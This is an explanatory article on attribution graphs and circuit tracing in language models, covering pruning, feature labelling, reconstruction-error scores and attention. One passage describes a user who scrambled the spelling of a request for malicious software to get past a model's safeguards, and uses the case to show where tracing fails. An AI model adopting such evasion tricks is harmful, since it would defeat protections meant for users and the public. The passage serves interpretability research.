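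where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. To see why, multiply the series by $\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A}$. Every term except the first cancels, so $\mathbf{B}(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A}) = \mathbf{A}$, and solving for $\mathbf{B}$ gives the formula. If the graph has several output nodes, the software averages their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of edges before they compute the shares, which makes negative edges harder to interpret. A feature that receives 3 from one node and −2 from another has a total input of only 1, but the two sources get shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Influence therefore measures how involved a node is, but a researcher has to check the signs of the edges to see whether the node raised or lowered the output.

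### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To make the graph readable, the software ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, 80 percent by default. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98 percent of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and that the pruned graph explains about 20 percent less than the full one.

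They also give figures for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score in the last column is the importance-weighted share of inputs to the graph's nodes that does not come from error nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors here.

| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
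| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds arbitrarily and by hand, to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph manageable for a person. Mao and colleagues chose differently in their study of agent memory, first keeping the 4,096 most influential features and then pruning to 80 percent of node influence and 95 percent of edge influence.

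The choice of threshold can remove a whole line of computation. In the small graph above, the influences of A, B, the error node, F and G add up to 1.75. The total exceeds 1 because a path's influence is counted at every node on it. F, A and the error node together account for 1.25, or 71 percent. A threshold of 70 percent would keep these three and drop B and G, so the pruned graph would omit a route that supplied a quarter of the output.

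### Labelling features

The steps so far do not require knowing what any feature means. Each feature node is identified only by its layer, position and index number. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages from a large text collection that activate it, ranging from the strongest activations to weaker ones, and checks which tokens' logits the feature directly raises or lowers.

Some features are easy to label. Many in the early layers are active on a particular word, and many in the late layers raise the logit of a particular token and get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes also considered which other features they connect to. This helps with labelling, but a label chosen to fit the graph isn't independent evidence for an interpretation of that graph.

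Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature from its example texts as detecting sums that end in 5, but the full set of sums showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. When this feature is active in ordinary text, the next number usually ends in 5, which explains the error. No such exhaustive check exists for concepts like refusal or harm, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels there to be worse.

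### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often contains several features that seem to play the same role. The prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", activates three features on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode, drawn as a single box in the diagram. Other boxes stand for features that promote the first letter of each word, and these lead to a box labelled "say DAG".

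Grouping is necessary partly because the dictionary divides concepts so finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. A box labelled "say during" would therefore have to contain different features for different prompts.

There is no fixed rule for what belongs in a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that are active in similar contexts or have similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also included features with mixed meanings if one suited the prompt. For example, their "Michael Jordan" group has a member that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They tried clustering features automatically, using the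 decoder vectors or the edges, but found no method that produced all the groups they needed.

Once the groups are chosen, the edge between two supernodes is calculated as a weighted average of the edges between their members. A target feature gets more weight if more of its input comes from outside its own group. Finally, researchers choose what to draw. Published diagrams often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues called the grouping "somewhat subjective" and did not measure how coherent their groups are or how much the simplified diagrams explain.

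### Attempts to automate the judgement

This labelling and grouping takes a researcher one to two hours per graph, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also describes it as significant manual labour. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also processes images, relied on human experts to derive the final circuits.

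Patel and colleagues tried the simplest kind of automation, having a language model read the graph. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes. It then named groups for the 50 most influential features, sorted the other features into them in batches, and merged or dropped groups. A heavily pruned graph cost about five cents to process, and a larger one with about 585 features cost about 60 cents.

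The automatic groups were compared with human groups from 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the only feature that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81 percent of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67 percent of the time for the human groups. In the other test, which used example texts instead of feature descriptions, it succeeded 82 percent of the time for both kinds of group.

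Groups score higher on these tests when their members resemble one another. A person may have good reason to group features that look different but have the same function on a particular prompt, and such a group could score badly. The automatic method can find such a group only by chance, because it doesn't use the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position. It did find a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, but on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

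In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) judge features by their behaviour on new prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and the researchers recorded where each feature was most active. One feature was better described as "say capital" than as a detector for "is", the word it had peaked on in the original prompt. On the new sentences it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital". The researchers then used fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name based on its pattern, and grouped features with the same role and name into a supernode.

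Of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph, this method placed 458 in eight supernodes, whereas a human annotator had placed 21 in five. To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Texas. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. Random features never produced the change. The experiment compares only the two sets of Texas features, because the suppressed features always came from the automatic method. It suggests that most of the extra features add little for this purpose, since the annotator's 21 worked almost as well.

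When Birardi and Paulo used automatic groups on both sides, swaps worked for 78 percent of pairs in questions about book authors but only 19 percent in questions about painters. They had adjusted the thresholds in their rules by hand on trial graphs, so some of the judgement had moved from the individual graph to the design of the rules. They did not measure how sensitive the results are to these thresholds.

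In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the edges themselves to group nodes, testing the method mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The method uses MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, but the grouping problem is the same. For each neuron, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, which separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the measured contributions from the descriptions alone.

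On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt, predictions from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the measured input contributions, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions. For output contributions, the correlations were 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because the system wrote 20 per group and the test used the best-scoring one. The system also can't determine the number of groups. Arora and colleagues set it by hand, at 64 for the questions about capitals and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice.

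Other systems have a language-model agent run experiments. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) writes code to observe one component of a circuit, proposes a role for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, the agent proposes another role. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a language model then groups the components by function. Both start from a circuit that someone has already located, so the agents label and group components but do not choose what to study.

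## Reconstruction error and what it hides

An attribution graph can fully break down a prediction only because it includes error nodes, which hold the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate of it. There is one error node per layer at each token position, so a ten-token prompt in a 36-layer model produces 360 of them. Error nodes have no incoming edges, which is why Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere".

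One error node can combine several unrelated things. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for Texas or for legal documents, and both concepts matter at the same layer and position. Their contributions are then combined in the same error vector. If one adds 5 to a later feature's input and the other subtracts 5, the edge from the error node to that feature is zero, and the graph doesn't show that anything is missing.

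### Why an exact match is no evidence

The local replacement model would match the original exactly even if its transcoders had no features. Their predictions would be zero, so the errors added back would equal the MLPs' entire outputs. The resulting graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs, and would explain nothing about the MLPs.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that when a replacement model exactly matches the original model on a prompt, the match includes the computation assigned to error nodes. A more useful measure is how much of the output depends on error nodes.

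### Replacement and completeness

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for this, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give them as formulas. With $\mathbf{B}$ for the influence matrix from the previous section and $t$ for the output node,

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_{v} B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_{v} B_{t,v}}$$

In the first formula, $e$ runs over the prompt's tokens. In the second, $v$ runs over the nodes that have inputs, which are the features and the output. $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that does not come directly from error nodes. The output has a weight of 1.

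The small graph from the previous section had tokens A and B, features F and G, and one error node. The tokens' influences were 0.375 and 0.25, so the replacement score is 0.625, and the error node accounts for the other 0.375. The completeness score takes one more step:

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from the error node | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
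| G | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.75 | | 1.375 |

Dividing 1.375 by 1.75 gives about 0.79. The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it is based on each node's immediate inputs and so gives partial credit. The replacement score counts a path only if it leads all the way back to a token.

### How errors compound

Deleting the error node from this graph lowers F's input from 4 to 3, which lowers the edge from F to the output from 2 to 1.5. The output also loses the error node's direct contribution of 1, so its input falls from 4 to 2.5. A third of that loss came through F, yet F would seem fully explained in a diagram that left out the error node.

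The loss of 37.5 percent equals the error node's influence only because F stays active. If F had a threshold of 3.5, an input of 3 would be too small to activate it, and the output would fall to the 1 it receives from G, a quarter of the original amount. Both scores would stay the same, because they are calculated from the graph with the errors in place.

Errors compound over long paths. Suppose each node in a chain gets 90 percent of its input from the node before it and 10 percent from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.9 for a chain of any length, but the replacement score is $0.9^n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, which is 0.81 for two steps, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

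Path length may explain why, in the best-known comparison of cross-layer and per-layer transcoders (CLTs and PLTs), the replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with PLTs, and replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. For a different prompt, an analogy about capitals, they report average path lengths of 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. Treating each graph as a simple chain gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported replacement scores. This calculation combines figures from two prompts, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the PLTs have a lower replacement score mainly because their paths have more steps.

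On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features in the first layer replace this path. If a PLT is missing just one feature in such a chain, the path ends at an error node, a problem that Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking".

A closer fit at each layer doesn't always improve the replacement model. In their report on circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues describe adding a linear shortcut from input to output in PLTs, which lowered the reconstruction error but did not raise the replacement score. They suspect that the shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the shortcut carries counts toward reconstruction, but only the part that comes from earlier features counts toward the replacement score.

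Accumulated error also matters more in some tasks than in others. In the image generators that *DifFRACT* examines, a small error can compound over 16 layers and four denoising steps into a substantial drift in the picture, but the model with transcoders still produced qualitatively the same images as the original.

### Scores in practice

The figures of 0.80 and 0.61 are often the ones to hand, but they describe a single graph. Ameisen and colleagues show averages over 260 prompts only as plots. The largest improvement in those plots comes from switching from PLTs to a CLT, and larger dictionaries bring further gains that gradually diminish. Two papers from 2026 give numbers for more than one prompt:

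| Source | Model and transcoder | Basis | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, CLT | One prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, PLTs | One prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, four CLTs | Averages over 100 prompts | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs | Approximate overall figures | 0.95 | 0.8 |

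These rows do not form a ranking. Zhuo and colleagues chose hard prompts. The next token had to be rare and absent from the prompt, and the model had to predict it correctly but with a probability of at most about 82 percent. Draye and colleagues used much smaller models, and one of their examples, the simple prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", has a replacement score of 0.77.

The number of active features also affects the scores. Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the worst reconstruction (32 percent of the variance unexplained, against 27 percent for the best) had the second-best replacement score, 0.589. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this score to its 452 active features per token, since the others had 360 or fewer. More active features create more paths for influence to travel without passing through error nodes.

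A graph can reach a perfect replacement score without a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from the MLP's own neurons and report a score of 1.0 when they included all of them. Such a graph has no error because it approximates nothing, but the researcher has to interpret every neuron. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active units and some measure of how interpretable they are.

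Scores can also change with the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested graphs of SAE features on 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. Both scores rose with the number of turns. One possible reason is that longer conversations spread the computation over more features, but the paper leaves the question open.

Pruning lowers the scores because it turns features into error. According to the joint report, when the software removes a feature, it adds the feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position. An error node in a pruned graph therefore combines the transcoder's reconstruction error with the output of the pruned features. A researcher can recover those features by pruning less, but the reconstruction error remains. The contributors found it best to train transcoders with about five to ten times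 as many active features as the final graph should have, and then to prune.

### What the errors contain

The reconstruction error could consist of random noise, concepts for which the dictionary has no feature, or structure that a list of directions cannot represent. Most of the direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether a linear map could predict the error from the original activity, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

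Suppose an activity vector is $x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ perpendicular, and the dictionary contains only $d_1$. The error is then $f_2 d_2$, the projection of $x$ onto $d_2$, which a linear map can compute exactly from $x$. Error made of missing features should therefore be linearly predictable from $x$, unlike random noise.

Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector's variance this way, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent depending on the SAE. They could predict the error's size better, typically explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. So a large part of the error is structured, and much of it looks like features that the SAE has not learned.

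The nonlinear part of the error, which the linear map could not predict, seems somewhat different from the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. More importantly, in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. If that pattern continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove it.

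*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that broad dictionaries run out of capacity. It compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialized SAEs left smaller errors on clinical text, and a smaller share of that error was linearly predictable. The general-purpose SAEs had evidently missed medical features that a dictionary of the same kind could learn.

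Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of SAE error each worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which removing the error nodes of residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model, while removing those of attention and MLP SAEs did less damage. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found SAE errors more damaging than random changes of equal size, but that this gap disappeared in later studies, which used the difference between two real activity vectors as the random change.

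These results may not carry over fully to transcoders. A transcoder has to predict the result of a computation, so it can make errors even when it has features for all the relevant concepts. The evidence on these errors is mainly about which layers they occur in. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 percent in the last of the 36 layers. The middle layers also tend to have more abstract features, so the errors are largest where a researcher would look for intermediate steps such as "Texas".

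Zhuo and colleagues reduced the error by adding features, but only slowly. Each doubling of the dictionary lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 percent. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary roughly 76 times as large, well beyond the range of sizes they tested.

### A request that became almost all error

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes prevented them from tracing how a model had recognized a request as harmful. A user asked the model to write malicious software and scrambled the spelling of the request to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

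They did not find this surprising, because the scrambled text was unlike typical prompts, so the transcoder was likely to predict the MLPs poorly. The model itself still processed the text well enough to refuse. This is a problem for using circuit tracing to investigate attacks, since attackers often choose unusual inputs on purpose. The problem also arises outside attacks. According to the joint report, error nodes are too prevalent in many graphs for the important circuits to be traced, and *circuit-tracer* warns that graphs with a large share of error may miss important mechanisms.

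### When a feature does not appear

Suppose the graph for the Dallas prompt had no "Texas" feature. It would be tempting to conclude that the model found "Austin" without using the concept of Texas. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The dictionary contains a feature for Texas.
- The feature is active whenever the model uses the concept.
- The feature survives pruning.
- The researcher recognizes it.

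The assumption about the dictionary is doubtful for all but the most common concepts. Ameisen and colleagues say that their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for everything the model might know, and the work on SAE errors also gives reason to doubt the assumption.

A feature can also exist but be inactive on a relevant prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe how narrow features can take over some of the cases a general feature would cover, leaving something like a feature for all US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A researcher who looked for the general feature in a prompt about New York would not find it active.

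Pruning can remove a feature that matters, as it did when it removed G and a quarter of the output from the small graph. A person can also easily misread a feature from examples, as the mislabelled addition features show. Even if all four assumptions hold, the concept might have acted by directing attention or by keeping another feature inactive, and the graph omits both effects by default.

A feature's absence from the graph can still be evidence that the model didn't use the concept. The evidence is stronger if the graph would have been likely to show the feature had the model used it. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50 percent probability that the model uses the concept of Texas, and the feature never appears unless it does. If the graph would show the feature 90 percent of the time when the model uses the concept, its absence lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If the graph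 would show it only half the time, the probability falls to about 33 percent. For a prompt like the scrambled request, where the graph would show almost nothing either way, the probability barely changes.

A researcher can use prompts that mention Texas openly to find which features respond to it, then look for those features in the unpruned Dallas graph. If they are absent and the error nodes around "Dallas" have little influence, that is some evidence that the model didn't use the concept. Another option, which the joint report recommends, is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen concept in the model's activity. A probe doesn't depend on the dictionary, but finding the concept this way would not show that the model used it.

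### What a score of 60 percent refers to

A replacement score of 0.6 means that, for a given prompt in the local replacement model, 60 percent of the total weight of all paths traced back from the output ends at tokens and 40 percent ends at error nodes. The score does not measure how much of the mechanism is known.

The 40 percent that comes from error nodes can include the whole reason the model prefers one answer to another. Suppose "Austin" receives 6 from features and 4 from error nodes, while "Houston" receives 6 from features and 2 from error nodes. If all the features trace back to tokens, the score for "Austin" is 0.6. But the features favour the two cities equally, so Austin's entire lead comes from error nodes. The graph might explain why the model names a city in Texas, but not why it names the capital.

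The score also doesn't measure how much of the other 60 percent anyone understands. It counts a feature in full whether or not a researcher can interpret it, which is why a graph of raw neurons scores 1.0. A published diagram usually shows only a small selection of the features, and the full graph's score doesn't apply to that selection.

Percentages can also mislead because the parts of a mechanism often can't be added up. In a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", a researcher who knows only the two ends is missing the step that the graph was supposed to reveal. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores more modestly, to track improvements in their dictionaries and to find prompts where the method performs poorly.

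### What a partial account can still establish

The visible part of a graph can still be right when the errors are large. Ameisen and colleagues report finding interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes, and they call their circuits a partial description of the model's computation. In the small graph, token A adds 3 to F's input whatever the error node contains. If a better dictionary later revealed a second route from "Dallas" to "Austin", the route through "Texas" could still exist.

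This defence works for claims that a route contributes to the answer, but not for claims that it is the only route or the main one, because those also depend on what the error nodes contain.

Even a single contribution in the graph may not match the effect of removing its source from the original model. The graph treats each error as a constant, but in the original model the error is a function of the MLP's input, $\epsilon(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)$, so it can depend on earlier tokens. F's input of 4 consists of 3 from A and 1 from the error node. Suppose that without A, the error would contribute 4 instead of 1. F's input would still be 4, so removing A from the original model would make no difference to F, despite the edge of 3 in the graph. To rule this out, a researcher has to change A in the original model and let the MLPs recompute their outputs.

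## What frozen attention and inactive features leave out

An error node marks a known gap and lowers the replacement and completeness scores. A graph made with perfect transcoders would have no such gaps, but it still wouldn't show why attention heads attended where they did or which features stayed inactive because others suppressed them. These omissions have no node in the graph and don't lower either score.

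The scores measure only how much influence comes from error nodes, so they don't reflect these omissions. Suppose the output gets all its input from one earlier token, through one attention head. Every path then ends at a token, so both scores are 1, regardless of what made the head attend to that token.

### "Sally" because of "Sally"

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the logit. It correctly shows that the completion depends on the earlier "Sally", but not why the model copied that word instead of another. The likely reason is that the second "Aunt" matches the first, which came just before "Sally".

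This kind of copying is called induction. Models with two attention layers and no MLPs can do it, and researchers had already used earlier methods to explain how. Ameisen and colleagues therefore concede that their graph could count as a step backwards.

A word can also seem unimportant in the graph because it acts by influencing where attention heads attend. The first "Aunt" helps determine where later heads attend, but the graph has no edge for that effect. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", "National" has almost no influence on "DAG" in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by directing attention.

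In the multiple-choice example, the missing step is harder to guess. The model was asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it chose B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", and to the letter "B" itself. It leaves out the important step of how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that are active on the correct option, and interventions showed that the answer depends on them. They guessed that a head attends to the option with these features and picks up its letter. They could not use their graph to test this guess against alternatives, such as the possibility that the model gives each letter and its answer a shared label and uses the label to attend directly to the letter.

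### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to address this gap. A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, before the softmax and leaving out scaling, is $x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}$. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives

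$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m^{i}\, a_n^{j}\,\big(d_m W_{QK}\, d_n^{\top}\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $a_m^{i}$ is the activity of feature $m$ at position $i$, and $d_m$ is its direction, written as a row. Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the position that attends (the query side) and one at the position it attends to (the key side). If their activities are 2 and 3 and the number in parentheses is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If that number is negative, the pair lowers the score and can keep the head from attending to that position.

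Most of a model's many attention heads have little to do with a given answer, so Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, which they call the head loading. A researcher can start from an important edge, find the heads that contributed most to it, and list the feature pairs behind those heads' attention scores.

### What the pairs revealed

For the second "Aunt" in the Sally prompt, the important heads seem to combine a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. The second search requires the "Sally" position to hold the information that Sally is an aunt's name. Other heads had moved that information there. Their attention scores came mainly from pairing a "first name" feature on "Sally" with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the word before.

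To test this account, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

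In the multiple-choice prompt, the pairs largely confirmed the earlier guess. The heads tended to attend to features for correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues checked this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They still could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but reconstruction error, represented by error nodes, hid the inputs from other positions.

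The extension also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received input from broadly similar features on "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends when the object and the colour match, and another attends when they don't. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

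Ordinary attribution graphs can't show this difference because each edge sums the contributions of all heads. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the inputs to these heads, attention shifted between the groups and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

### What the extension costs

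Head loadings between transcoder features are hard to calculate because a signal can pass through several heads on its way from one feature to the other. If two features are five layers apart and each layer has 16 heads, the signal can go through one of the heads or skip the layer each time. That gives $17^5$ routes, or about 1.4 million, before counting the positions it could pass through.

Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing SAE features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They had also tried replacing attention with transcoder-like features and training SAEs on the output of each attention layer, but errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. But with SAEs in the residual stream, the edges pass through the original MLPs and are no longer linear. The measured effects may therefore hold only for the prompt being studied, which is the problem that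 had led researchers to use transcoders.

The number of feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 active features at each position, a head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions. In a 50-token prompt, a head can attend between 1,275 combinations of positions, which would give almost 13 million feature pairs per head. In practice, researchers look only at heads and positions with high loadings.

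Even a complete list of pairs explains only one position's score. The softmax turns scores into attention weights by comparing all positions. If a head gives "Sally" a score of 4 and one other name a score of 2, "Sally" gets 88 percent of the attention. If the other name's score rises to 4, "Sally" gets only 50 percent, although its own score has not changed. The method can also break down the scores of competing positions, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the positions that mattered.

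### Later work on attention

"Selects the correct answer" accurately describes what the head from the multiple-choice example does on that prompt, but it is too narrow as a general description. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, looked at the texts on which the head was most active and found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it. It does this when the model classifies the sentiment of a text and when it follows a dialogue between two speakers.

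Feature pairs can also fail to show where a rule stops applying. Luger and colleagues studied a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Based on the pairs, the head seemed to do this for any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Another approach replaces attention as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces the original attention heads with thousands of simpler ones, only a few of which are active at a time. In February 2026, OpenMOSS announced "complete replacement models" that combine Lorsa with transcoders, on the project page for *Llamascopium*, its library for training sparse dictionaries. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer,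 Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a public tool that draws circuit graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Each Lorsa head has its own node, and users can see which feature pairs made it attend.

Using Lorsa puts attention into the graph but also makes it part of the substitute. Frozen attention weights at least come from the original model, whereas Lorsa learns new rules for where to attend, which might differ from the original's. Luger and colleagues add that each Lorsa head can write in only one direction, so the method may split a single behaviour such as induction into many pieces.

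Some researchers analyze the original attention instead. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few interpretable components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces signals through the original query-key matrices without a replacement model.

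Researchers can also simplify a model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained to attend to fewer positions. The sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer connections between positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of the effects between features. Both versions had replacement scores above 80 percent, so the score did not reflect how much harder the ordinary model's attention would be to explain. However, an explanation of the retrained model may not apply to the original one.

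Frozen attention is still in use. *DifFRACT* used recorded attention weights in June 2026, and Luger and colleagues wrote in May that the field did not yet know how to break attention layers into readable units the way transcoders do for MLPs.

### Features that other features switch off

The graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt. This keeps the graph manageable, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being off.

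Ameisen and colleagues describe such a case. Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes and doesn't name a sport when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. A group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. These features seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them.

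The graph leaves out suppression that is strong enough to turn a feature off. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 5 from features that respond to any question. If the question names Batkin, nothing opposes this input, so the feature is active and appears in the graph. If the question names Jordan, "known entity" features contribute −6, which brings the total to −1. The feature is then inactive, and the graph shows neither the feature nor the −6 edge. If the suppression had been only −3, the feature would have stayed weakly active and the graph would have shown the negative edge.

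The graph for "Basketball" can account for every input to that answer, but it leaves out why the model answered at all. This matters for understanding hallucinations, because an invented answer may depend on "can't answer" features that should have been active but were not. When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he had not written. Some "known entity" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

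The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They could then add the inactive features to the Jordan graph and calculate their inputs, including the negative ones. This works when a researcher already suspects what to compare, but it gives up some of the method's ability to reveal mechanisms no one thought to look for. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed, though they present this only as an idea.

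Studying the transcoder's fixed weights instead of individual prompts can still miss cases where one feature suppresses another. Many of those weights have no real effect in practice, so a natural filter keeps only connections between features that are active together. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and the filter removes their connection.

### How far the known-name account extends

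Interventions supported much of the account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. However, activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer, and the successful interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity.

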